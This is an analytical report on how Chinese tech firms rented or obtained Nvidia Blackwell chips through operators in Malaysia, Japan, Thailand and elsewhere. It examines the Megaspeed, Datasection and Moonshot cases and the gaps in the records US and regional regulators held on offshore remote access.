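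Nvidia's account of how it treated Megaspeed has changed several times. In October 2025, four months after Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list, a spokesman told the Times that Nvidia staff had visited that week and found "a small commercial cloud". He confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not explain why. In November 2025, Nvidia said it had asked the US government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and been told it did not. About nine months later, its general counsel told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang gave the Senate a different reason, testifying that Megaspeed had resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

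These versions are just about compatible. Nvidia might have stopped selling in June 2025 for one reason and had other reasons for not resuming. But its spokesman said the ban covered all sales and shipments, and the GB300 chips reached Malaysia five months after it began. Aivres probably supplied them under the July order. Either the ban did not apply to Nvidia's partners or nobody enforced it on them. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026. Nvidia has since told Reuters that it is completing its due diligence on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

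Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, was spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023 and went on to buy about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese firms get around export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

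Megaspeed disputes that it obstructed anyone. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports a company statement that it had cooperated with US inspectors and took export controls seriously. This does not directly contradict Jensen Huang's testimony, because Megaspeed could have cooperated with government agents in June 2025 and been less welcoming to Nvidia's staff.

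### The Entity List

On 23 November 2026, BIS put seven companies on the Entity List: Apex, Speedmatrix, Swiftdata, three Megaspeed companies and MSFusion, which is in Malaysia. BIS's November 2026 rule, which requires chip exporters to look for direct or indirect Chinese control of their customers, had taken effect four days earlier.

BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. The rule does not specify which chips might have reached the wrong users or through which sites. A committee from several departments decides which companies to list, and it does not need the proof a criminal court would require. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

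The BIS rule also did not explain why Apex was listed or mention that Alibaba owned it. Bloomberg reported that this may be the first time Washington has put an Alibaba unit on the list. The listing makes it very difficult to send Apex any controlled American goods, but Apex was buying computing power, and Megaspeed's companies imported the machines. The listing may hurt Apex mostly by making other businesses unwilling to deal with it.

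Megaspeed had begun losing data centre capacity before the US blacklisting. In spring 2026, Bridge Data Centres ended Megaspeed's Malaysian contract and gave the 68.4 megawatts to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. After the blacklisting, the operator DayOne dropped Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit (Malaysiakini, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise every data centre operator not to host or serve any of the seven blacklisted firms (Faisal, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, 2026).

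Ten days before the listing, Malaysia's trade ministry was still checking whether companies had lawfully re-exported any chips they had brought in, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026). Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that Singapore's investigation was also continuing. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around American export controls.

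### What the arrangement may have hidden

Alibaba's use of Apex looks like ordinary discretion about a rental. Apex had a bland name and Alibaba announced nothing, but a diligent US official could have found Apex's parent in Singapore's company register and the charge in Malaysia's. Alibaba was not obviously hiding from Nvidia either. According to Stanciuc's summary of The Information's account, Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022. Unlike in the smaller Malaysian rental, Nvidia seems to have brought the parties together.

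Megaspeed's nationality matters more, because the headquarters test applied to its purchases. Nvidia's compliance team decided that Megaspeed was a Singaporean company with "no China shareholders". But the test depends on where a company is headquartered, and managers in China can run a company owned by a foreign shareholder. A human resources manager at the Singapore office told the Times that most of the directors lived in China and seldom visited, that Tan was never there, and that most of the clients were Chinese. In the Entity List rule, BIS gives "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies.

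BIS has not publicly said that Megaspeed failed the headquarters test. If Megaspeed did fail, its imports from June 2024 until at least May 2025, when the law became disputed, were probably unlawful even if every chip is still in Malaysia. A Singaporean director and an unreachable shell company would then have hidden that failure, the fact that mattered most to exporters.

Alibaba could also have been more than a tenant. The Times noted that a rental can be unlawful if the operator is acting on behalf of a Chinese company. Apex advanced close to the full price of the machines and held a charge, a type of security claim, over equipment. Grunewald remarks that it almost looks as if Alibaba owned the chips. But a charge gives its holder no right to the property unless there is a default, and a large customer of a new company might well insist on one. Apex's main agreement ran until March 2028.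 Alibaba looks like a tenant that paid early if Megaspeed keeps the machines after that and can rent them to somebody else, but much more like a buyer if Apex can take them or decide where they go. Nobody has published the terms that would settle this.

How Alibaba used the computing power raises another legal question. The New York Times reported that Alibaba had co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou with strong ties to China's military, where researchers have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. It is unclear whether the lab used any of Megaspeed's chips. Alibaba called the report groundless and denies doing military work. Renting computing power was normally lawful, but if the lab used the chips for military intelligence and a supplier knew, that rule would not have protected the supplier.

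The evidence of smuggling is weaker than the evidence of unusual ownership and finance. Two people told the Times that smugglers sometimes took chips into China that were meant for data centres such as the one in Johor. The Information's sources said Megaspeed's chips either served Chinese customers from Southeast Asia or went to China. One person told Culper that Megaspeed had installed "dummy servers" at the Bridge site and diverted the real ones. Culper offers no second source for this, and Bridge declined to say why it had dropped the tenant. All of these people are anonymous. Several appear to know the business well, and they could be right, but no one has published a shipping document or serial number that places one of Megaspeed's chips in China.

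The closest thing to physical evidence may be a report carried by The Straits Times that a site in China tied to Alice Huang had used Nvidia's Blackwell technology. Chinese companies could not lawfully import Blackwell chips, so Blackwell equipment there would be strong evidence that somebody had broken the rules, but it would not show that Megaspeed had. Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025, according to the company, so her link to a site does not by itself make it a Megaspeed site. Two people who know Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, involving about 240,000 banned chips. Grunewald says it is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases.

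Alibaba says that BIS listed Apex in error because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", and it has promised to pursue every legal remedy. That statement could be true and still leave the main question open, because Apex paid for computing and Speedmatrix had the chips. Megaspeed has issued a broader denial, saying that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and categorically denying smuggling. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion.

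Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips. If it published their serial numbers and locations, outsiders could check them against Nvidia's sales and the Malaysian import records. That would resolve most of the argument about the missing 50,000 chips, though it would do less to establish who really ran Megaspeed.

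## ByteDance in Malaysia and Tencent in Japan

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, have also arranged to use tens of thousands of Nvidia chips abroad, and neither seems to have announced its deals. Most of what the public knows about ByteDance's project in Malaysia comes from the operator, Nvidia and unnamed people. Tencent's deal with the Japanese company Datasection is much better documented, because Datasection is listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and had to tell investors about its biggest contracts, though its notices about them do not name Tencent.

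### ByteDance's 36,000 chips

The Wall Street Journal reported on 12 March 2026 that ByteDance was working with the operator Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems would hold roughly 36,000 B200 chips, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*. That is 72 chips per system, the same as in INF Tech's racks. ByteDance planned to use the chips for AI research outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide, Reuters wrote in its summary of the Journal's report. ByteDance was also in talks about more chips in Indonesia, according to The Decoder.

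Aolani would get the servers from Aivres, the Californian company that also supplied INF Tech's racks and most of Megaspeed's servers. Particle.news' *ByteDance Taps Malaysia Cloud to Access 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell Chips* describes Aolani as the formal owner and operator of the cluster. A sale to an independent Malaysian operator avoided the dispute over purchases by Chinese subsidiaries, which BIS did not address until May 2026.

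The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $5 million per system. INF Tech's and Megaspeed's racks cost $3.1 million to $3.5 million each. The estimate for Aolani may be higher because it includes networking and storage, or because prices have risen.

It is less clear who would pay for the servers, and TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) does not say. Aolani told the Journal that it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware, so it could hardly have paid for a project some twenty-five times that size itself. ByteDance might have paid in advance, as Alibaba's company Apex did with Megaspeed, or a bank might have lent against a long contract with ByteDance. If ByteDance supplied nearly all the money, regulators could ask who the real buyer was, as they could with Alibaba.

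Aolani told Reuters it complied fully with the export rules. Nvidia said it had no objection to the arrangement, according to TechRepublic, which also describes Aolani as a cleared Nvidia partner. The public learned of ByteDance's intentions from the Journal's unnamed sources. ByteDance is a private company, so it has no public shareholders to inform and holds no earnings calls where an analyst could ask about Malaysia.

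The project was still a plan in March 2026, and the price depended on it going ahead. The project was also only part of what ByteDance wanted to buy. TechRepublic cites a *South China Morning Post* report that the company intended to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell the relevant products into China.

### Datasection's unnamed customer

Datasection was a marketing services company until it moved into AI infrastructure in 2024, according to Benzinga (2025). In a press release of 4 July 2025, Datasection said it had procured 5,000 B200 chips for a planned data centre in Osaka. It was building the cluster at the request of a potential client, "one of the world's largest cloud service providers".

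Six days later, Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) gave the price. The customer would pay $135 million a year for three years, or $406 million in all, which comes to about $3.09 per chip per hour. Datasection could extend the contract for two more years at its own discretion. It withheld the customer's identity at the customer's request and because of its own confidentiality obligations.

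The contract went through an intermediary, NowNaw Japan, a Tokyo company founded in October 2022 with capital of 10 million yen (about $70,000). Datasection published NowNaw's address and the name and 90% stake of its representative director, Reika Omi. Investors could find out who owned the intermediary but not who would ultimately pay the $406 million.

In October 2025 Datasection announced a bigger contract with the same customer, again through NowNaw, for a data centre under construction in Sydney. It revised the terms that December in its *(Change to Disclosure Items) Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025), after the customer agreed to pay to set up a cluster for its exclusive use and Datasection replaced the planned B200 chips with newer B300s. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026) also describes an interim service.

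| Contract | Chips | What the customer was to pay | Who owned the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka, July 2025 | 5,000 B200s | $135 million a year for three years | Datasection |
| Interim service, September 2025 | Not stated | About $33 million a month in early 2026 | An unnamed overseas company |
| Sydney, October 2025, revised in December | 10,000 B300s | $297 million a year for three years, plus $74 million for setup | Datasection |

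The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the customer was Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter, in a passage that Wccftech quotes. Barron's also identified Tencent, citing a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The Financial Times put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion, which matches Datasection's own notices. The Osaka contract and the original Sydney contract, at $800 million over three years, total $1.206 billion. With the December revision, the total was already about $1.37 billion.

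Tencent did not deny the reports. It said its use of cloud services was "both transparent and legal", according to an account of the Financial Times' article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The deal was legal under the rules of the time, but the claim of transparency is harder to accept, since Datasection says it left the customer's name out of its notices at the customer's request. Tencent may have meant that it had been open with regulators or suppliers, which outsiders cannot check.

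Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said contracts run through a partner to protect client data, according to MEXC. That may be true, but a company can also sign a confidentiality agreement directly with its customer. Using NowNaw also helped a customer that wanted privacy, because Datasection could truthfully name NowNaw as its counterparty. The arrangement does not seem to have hidden Tencent from Datasection, which knew its customer well enough to discuss security design and describe its rank in the industry.

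Datasection also hired NowNaw to develop software for running large clusters and to handle part of the operation and maintenance of the first Japanese project. This work makes NowNaw look more substantial than the company that the unnamed Chinese developer registered in Kuala Lumpur, although both kept a customer's name out of some records.

### Were the chips in Japan?

Only 5,000 of the deal's 15,000 chips were meant for Japan, though press accounts usually describe the whole deal as Japanese. The customer may not have used those 5,000 in the first year. Benzinga, following the Financial Times, wrote in December 2025 that Datasection already had the B200s in an Osaka-area data centre. But in August 2026 Datasection told investors that its projects in Japan, Australia and Thailand had been due to start in stages from July 2026 and that full operation would be late. By then, w.media's *Japan's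 Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* had placed the first Japanese project in Inzai, near Tokyo, with 5,000 B300s in 635 servers. Datasection had bought 635 such servers in May for about $325 million.

The customer did get the interim service, starting in September 2025. It had asked for extra capacity early, and Datasection met the request with servers belonging to what it called a leading overseas company in AI infrastructure. Datasection withheld that company's name too, again at the company's request, and its August notice does not give the servers' location or chip model. The service cost an average of $33.2 million a month in early 2026, almost as much as Osaka and Sydney were to cost together. At the Osaka price, that amount would have paid for nearly 15,000 chips.

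Datasection bought this capacity through Inno Japan, a company that NowNaw had set up, and sold it to the customer through NowNaw. In August 2026, Datasection agreed to cancel its part of the deal, effective 1 April. NowNaw would pay Datasection $35 million as a "project structuring and referral fee". The two companies based the fee on Datasection's expected gross profit for the remaining eighteen months. If the fee was close to that profit, Datasection had been earning about 6% on the service.

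A referral fee would make most sense if NowNaw expected to keep the business. The notice does not specify whether the customer kept using the servers. If the customer did, the largest active part of the arrangement is now between private companies and an unnamed partner, and Datasection no longer has a contract to report.

### Why operators disclose what tenants withhold

Stock exchanges make listed companies report contracts large enough to affect the share price. Datasection's sales in the year to March 2025 were about 2.9 billion yen, according to its forecast revision that November, and the Osaka contract alone would bring in more than six times as much each year. Datasection could hardly have kept the contract from its shareholders. Tencent had no comparable duty, because $135 million a year is very little for a company with $31 billion in revenue in a single quarter.

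Investors need to know the value of a contract and whether the customer can pay, but they often don't need the customer's name. International accounting standards likewise require companies to report when one customer accounts for 10% or more of revenue, but not to identify it. The phrase "one of the world's largest cloud service providers" suggested that the customer could pay without revealing whether it was Tencent, Alibaba or Amazon.

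Datasection disclosed more about another customer. It said a cluster of 4,696 B200s near Bangkok would serve a client based in the United States, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*. A careful reader might have wondered why it gave only one customer's nationality, though the American client may simply have been less concerned about disclosure.

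Lenders ask harder questions because they have more money at risk. MEXC reports that the first 10,000 B300s for Sydney would cost $521 million, far more than Datasection could pay from its sales. A lender would want to know who was behind NowNaw, which had $70,000 in capital. The lender may promise to keep the answer secret, but its claim on the equipment is often recorded in a public register, as Apex's claim on Speedmatrix was. In another case, Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that a company called Shuoyao borrowed $14 million against Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive.

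Planning files can help confirm that a data centre exists and show roughly how big it is, because a developer seeking permission to build usually has to describe the building, its power supply and its backup generators. The developer has no reason to list the companies that will log in to the servers, and may not know them yet.

Some customers can be identified from filings. ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of the British cloud company Nscale's 2025 sales, according to Nscale filings cited by Dina (2026) in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*. Tracing customers this way works best with small operators, for which one Chinese tenant can be most of the business. Tencent's lease with the American cloud company Oracle, signed in 2026, covers about 100,000 chips in several data centres in South-East Asia. It was worth about $7 billion over five years, several times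 the value of the Datasection contracts, but it became public through people who spoke to the Financial Times.

*Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) reports that neither company has said which chips the deal covers. The price is about $1.60 per chip per hour, roughly half of what Datasection charged for B200s in Osaka. Tencent may have negotiated a large discount for volume and for paying about 30% upfront, or many of the chips may be older than Blackwell.

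Tencent's accounts show signs of such deals. Its cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, by $2.06 billion, which its chief financial officer, John Lo, attributed partly to prepayments for computing power. Thirty per cent of the Oracle contract would be about $2.1 billion, but the match may be a coincidence, since Dina does not say when Tencent paid.

Chinese companies are quite open about data centres abroad when they have something to sell. Grey reports in *Tencent Cloud launches Osaka Cloud Region and third data center in Japan* that Tencent announced its own facility in the Osaka area, after two in Tokyo. A cloud company has to tell potential customers where its servers are, but it gains nothing by advertising that it rents servers from another company.

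### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia defended both Datasection's and ByteDance's arrangements with a statement that began "By design". In the version Stocktwits quotes, its spokesperson said the export rules allow approved firms to build and run clouds outside the controlled countries. The spokesperson added that winning those clouds' business was critical to American technology leadership and good for national and economic security.

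Nvidia was right about the law at the time, since ordinary commercial rentals were still lawful. But "by design" suggests that officials wanted this result, and there is little evidence that they did. Biden officials worried about remote access, the House of Representatives passed bills to restrict it, and BIS did restrict it in November 2026. It seems more likely that the gap arose because the rules were written for goods. Successive officials knew about the gap and were slow to close it. "Approved" may also mislead. Exporters generally needed no government licence to supply a Malaysian operator, so in Aolani's case the approval was probably Nvidia's own.

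The economic argument depends on what the Chinese tenants would have done otherwise. If they could have bought enough good chips from Huawei, refusing to serve them would only have moved the sales to a Chinese rival. In late 2026 they could not, because Chinese chip production fell short of demand, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story based on four people familiar with the companies' plans. Nvidia's case is stronger over a longer period, because the money Chinese companies cannot spend on its chips will help Chinese suppliers improve.

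### What Tencent told investors

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, made much the same prediction on the company's earnings call on 18 November 2026, the day before BIS's new limits took effect. He expected the controls to "speed up" China's chip industry and said all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic supply, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. But he also called the rule "unfortunate" and a setback for everyone in China, and said training Tencent's next Hunyuan model would take longer.

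This was a fairly frank admission for a company that had asked an operator to keep its name secret. A rule about foreign data centres could slow Hunyuan's training only if Tencent had been counting on chips in them. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said the cloud business would not suffer, because it mostly runs finished models for customers and could do that on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. So investors learned what kind of work depended on offshore compute, though Ganglani's account of the call mentions no operator, country or contract.

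Alibaba was also open about the rules' general effect. It warned that they could affect some of its plans to build data centres abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rules would affect the next year's products. Once the limits threatened growth, listed companies had to explain the problem to shareholders and had less reason to protect the arrangement by keeping quiet.

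In December 2026, AsiaOne reported that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance were also moving part of their spending, but none of the three had decided how much, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. All three remained reluctant to discuss specific sums and did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

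## Kimi K3 and the US attempt to map offshore access

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone can download. K3 scored almost as well on benchmarks as the latest American models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Six days later a White House official accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips it should not have had. Within days, BIS began listing the countries where Chinese companies get American chips, including countries where they only rent the chips, which was lawful.

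### An unnamed party in Thailand

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X on 22 July that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* quotes the post. He added that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips to train its models, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters story. He did not name the party in Thailand. The GB300 is the Blackwell-generation chip that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia in November 2025.

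The difference between "acquired" and "accessed" matters legally because shipping GB300s to China needed a licence and renting them from a Thai operator did not. Reuters' paraphrase blurs this difference by saying that Moonshot acquired the servers and then used them in Thailand, which would be a purchase by a Chinese company outside China. Moonshot probably obtained its chips for K3 between May 2025 and May 2026, and officials later disagreed about whether such purchases were legal during that period.

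Press reports of the post describe no evidence for the chip claims. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained K3 on the answers of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that he presented no evidence for that either, and several researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected for this reason. Kratsios may have been relying on intelligence that he could not publish and that outsiders therefore cannot judge.

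Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded" and said that China respected intellectual property, a reply that addresses the distillation charge more than the one about chips. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the distillation charge and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

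On the day of the post, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklisting. An administration official told The Information that discussions about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were only preliminary.

### Blackwell chips inside China

About a week after the post, The Information published an account of K3's training that pointed to China instead. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, people with knowledge of the matter said that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips in the data centres of two Chinese firms. Neither firm had enough chips, so Moonshot linked eight-chip servers across several data centres. Tom's Hardware wrote that the arrangement got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls, so the data centres were presumably in China.

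The Information's account does not match Kratsios's version well. GB300 chips normally come in racks of 72, like the ones Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered, rather than in servers of eight. Moonshot may have used both, since it was so short of chips that it would probably have taken whatever it could find. But if The Information's sources are right, Moonshot did much of the training in China on smuggled chips, and any chips in Thailand were a supplement.

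*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises a November Bloomberg report on another deal. According to documents described by Bloomberg, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, for $64.8 million. That is probably 256 chips, far too few to train a model like K3, which had been released before the agreement. The servers belonged to a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents do not show where that company got them. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US licence.

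Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. The owner had borrowed about $30 million from a Beijing bank to buy the servers, using them and the Moonshot contract as security. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. This seems to weaken Moonshot's denial, although someone might have removed the name because it was wrong.

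Bloomberg estimated that the Qingyang price was about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. Prices like that give a Chinese developer a strong reason to rent abroad even if it can find smuggled chips at home, and Moonshot apparently tried to. In early November, Hess (2026) wrote in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that the company was looking for chips in Europe. Later that month, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia after Washington restricted such rentals, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At American prices, that money would have bought about ten times as much computing as the Qingyang contract.

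None of these reports identifies the party in Thailand. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed's Thai company in November, which invites speculation, but the reason BIS gave, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, did not mention Moonshot.

### Two lists of countries

In August, Bloomberg reported that BIS's enforcement arm was reviewing how Chinese AI companies gained access to Nvidia hardware overseas, and The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* summarises that report. The review began a few days after Kratsios's post, which he had not coordinated with the Commerce Department. It may have been the same as an investigation that a BIS spokesperson described to The Information in late July. The spokesperson said the agency was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips.

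The enforcement staff were listing countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China and, separately, countries where Chinese firms used the chips remotely. Unlike the smuggling list, the remote-access list was odd work for enforcement staff, because the practice was legal and there was usually nobody to prosecute. It was also unclear whether BIS had the power to regulate cloud services.

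The evidence about K3 points at least as much to smuggling as to legal access, though The Next Web wrote that K3 had shown Chinese firms could get Blackwell chips by entirely legal means. Whatever Moonshot had done, the earlier deals by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were good reasons to compile a remote-access list.

These deals are hard to sort by country because the parties and the chips can be in different places. Alibaba's contract was in Singapore and the chips were in Malaysia. Tencent's intermediary was in Tokyo, but most of the chips it reserved were for Sydney. A list based on where the chips are would leave out Singapore in the Alibaba case, although Singapore had the best records of who was paying. Malaysia probably belonged on both of BIS's lists, so an official could not tell from a country's name alone whether its data centres were a problem.

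BIS already knew about remote access. It had warned suppliers about some Chinese customers twice in 2025, and by August 2026 newspapers had described rentals in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan. Anyone could have quickly drafted most of the remote-access list from newspaper reports.

BIS more likely lacked a systematic count of the chips, operators and customers. It may also have wanted an official record to support new restrictions. Later in August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that a small group of officials was already preparing such restrictions. Both explanations could be true, since officials drafting a rule need to know roughly how many deals it would affect.

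Other parts of the government may have known more. Kratsios was confident enough to name Thailand in public, but nobody has reported whether Commerce had the same information. Intelligence about a Thai data centre might also be hard to use in a licensing decision or in court.

According to The Next Web, the Commerce Department drafted a rule to curb chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because it feared diversion, but shelved it. If the rule had required licences, BIS would have learned the buyer's name, the number of chips and their stated use from each application.

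### What Washington had on file

The table sets out the main records of an offshore rental as they stood in August 2026.

| Record | Who had it | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence application | BIS | The buyer, the chips and their stated use | Any sale that needed no licence |
| End-use check | BIS, usually with the host government's help | Whether the servers are there that day | Who logs in, and where the servers go next |
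| Chip maker's sales data | Nvidia or AMD | The direct buyer and sometimes the next one | Later resales and the operator's customers |
| Customs entry | The importing country | The importer, the goods and their value | What happens after the port |
| Company register | Singapore or Malaysia | Directors, shareholders, charges and some accounts | The rental itself and often the owners abroad |
| Planning and power files | Local authorities and utilities | The building and its electricity supply | The servers and their users |
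| Rental contract | The operator and its customer | The customer, the price and the term | The workload, and the end user if an intermediary signed |

In most cases BIS had no licence application to examine, because an independent operator in Malaysia or Thailand could receive Blackwell chips without a licence. Exporters to Thailand have needed individual licences only since 19 November 2026, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Scandal Highlights Geopolitical Battle Over AI and Chip Exports* (2026). BIS did have some useful applications from a few firms that had kept asking for permission to ship chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. From these, the agency would have learned that Alibaba wanted its own machines there, but not how many it was renting from others.

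BIS's January 2026 policy on selling weaker chips such as the H200 to China already required an applicant supplying a cloud company to list the intended remote users with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The law firm Fenwick also notes a duty to verify that users will not transfer the weights of models they train on the chips to anyone not already disclosed to BIS. BIS had no such list of remote users for a much faster Blackwell chip in Kuala Lumpur.

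An accurate licence application can go out of date. A Beijing firm took over the lease on the 200 servers in Malaysia that an American cloud company was meant to use. If BIS had required a licence for those servers, the application could have truthfully named the American company as the user, and BIS would have learned about the change only if somebody had a duty to report it.

American export declarations provide some of the missing information. Exporters generally have to file one, naming the recipient, when valuable goods leave the United States. Any servers that Aivres shipped to Indonesia from California should therefore have left a record naming Indosat or its agent, but not INF Tech. A server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia does not pass through American customs.

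The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how computing power builds up and is used over time. BIS's files were mostly about shipments, but after a chip has crossed the border, its operator can give a new user access to it every hour for five years.

### What an inspector can check

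End-use checks are the nearest BIS comes to observing the chips directly, but they can be slow. At Megaspeed, which BIS already suspected, nine months passed between an official's first visit and the formal check. At that pace, the agency could hardly have visited every data centre with a Chinese tenant.

More inspectors would mainly help against smuggling. They might visit ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia repeatedly and find all 500 racks in place, but still not know whether ByteDance was using them to recommend videos or train a new model.

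To learn that, an inspector would have to read the rental contracts and the operator's access logs. The contracts may name only an intermediary. The logs would show accounts and network addresses, but an engineer can route traffic through another country. Power measurements can distinguish a busy cluster from an idle one and may suggest a long training run, but they do not identify the customer. An operator might show an inspector all of this voluntarily, particularly if it wanted to keep buying American chips, but BIS would depend on the operator's cooperation and the accuracy of its records.

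### What Nvidia could tell BIS

Nvidia knows who it sells to, but the buyer is often a server maker. For INF Tech's racks, Nvidia's sales records would list Aivres. They would include Indosat only if Aivres reported its sale, and INF Tech only if someone asked who would use the racks. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists resale by third parties outside China as a gap in the American controls.

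Nvidia can ask its partners for this information, but stricter audits led the Malaysian data centre and its Chinese customer to put a local company on the paperwork. A chip maker that relies on its partners' answers can therefore have records that look complete but name the wrong customer.

BIS apparently did not routinely get complete sales data, since it had to request Nvidia's records on Megaspeed about a year after Megaspeed began importing chips. If Nvidia could undercount such a large customer's purchases by 50,000 chips, BIS could not safely rely on Nvidia's figures for other customers.

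### The view from Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore and Malaysia each had part of the information about Alibaba's arrangement. Singapore had the records of Apex's owner and Megaspeed's deposits, while Malaysia had the customs entries and the record of Apex's charge. If the suppliers shipped directly to Malaysia, a Singaporean official would have seen large sums of money but few machines. A Malaysian customs officer would have seen billions of dollars' worth of servers arriving for a company with a storefront address.

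Each set of records was suspicious on its own, but an official needed both to see that Alibaba was probably paying for the machines. Reporters and a short seller eventually combined them. Singapore and Malaysia could have done the same for each other or for Washington, and may have done so privately once the investigations began.

Customs entries are the best public source on volume. The Malaysian entries for November 2025 include the model and number of Megaspeed's chips. C4ADS combined Southeast Asian trade data with company records and Chinese government records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached Chinese users. But a chip that stays in Malaysia to serve a Chinese customer produces the same import entry as one that serves a Malaysian bank. A chip that a smuggler later sends on under a false description may also produce that entry.

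Company registers can identify a Chinese parent when the chain of owners is short and truthfully reported. They worked well for Apex but badly for the unnamed developer's company in Kuala Lumpur, which had Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. A customer can also rent servers in Malaysia without having a subsidiary there. Both registers would miss a customer that owned nothing locally, as was apparently the case with INF Tech in Indonesia.

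Malaysian authorities also knew a lot about the buildings. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese technology companies spending billions on enormous data centres in Malaysia and straining local resources. Officials dealing with that strain would ask how much power a site needed. They had much less reason to ask whose model was running there, because Malaysian law allowed Chinese companies to rent servers.

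A landlord may not know who is using its site either. YTL's tenant in Johor was Megaspeed, and Alibaba was Megaspeed's customer. When Bridge Data Centres replaced Megaspeed with another tenant, the building and its power supply did not change, so a planning file from before the switch would still have been accurate except about who was using the site.

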